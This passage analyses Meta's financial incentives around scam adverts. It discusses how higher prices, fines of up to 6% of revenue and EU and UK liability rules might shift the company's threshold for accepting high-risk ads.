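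Charging likely scammers higher prices can have the opposite effect. In this example, doubling the price would raise the threshold from 20% to 40%. Lawfare similarly argues that the extra income may encourage Meta to accept risky adverts as much as the higher price discourages scammers from buying them.

Fines change this calculation only if they are large or depend on how many scams run. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that Meta expected $1 billion in fines but earned $3.5 billion every six months from high-risk adverts. A fine of 6% of $164.5 billion would be about $9.9 billion, or roughly 17 months of that income. Liability for victims' losses grows with each scam, so it should affect the threshold more directly. Carrier Management (2025) reports an internal Meta estimate that liability rules in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion.

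The EU's planned liability would probably have a narrower effect, because it depends on the platform knowing about the fraud. It would give a platform a strong reason to act quickly on reports, but much less reason to lower the threshold for adverts that nobody has reported.
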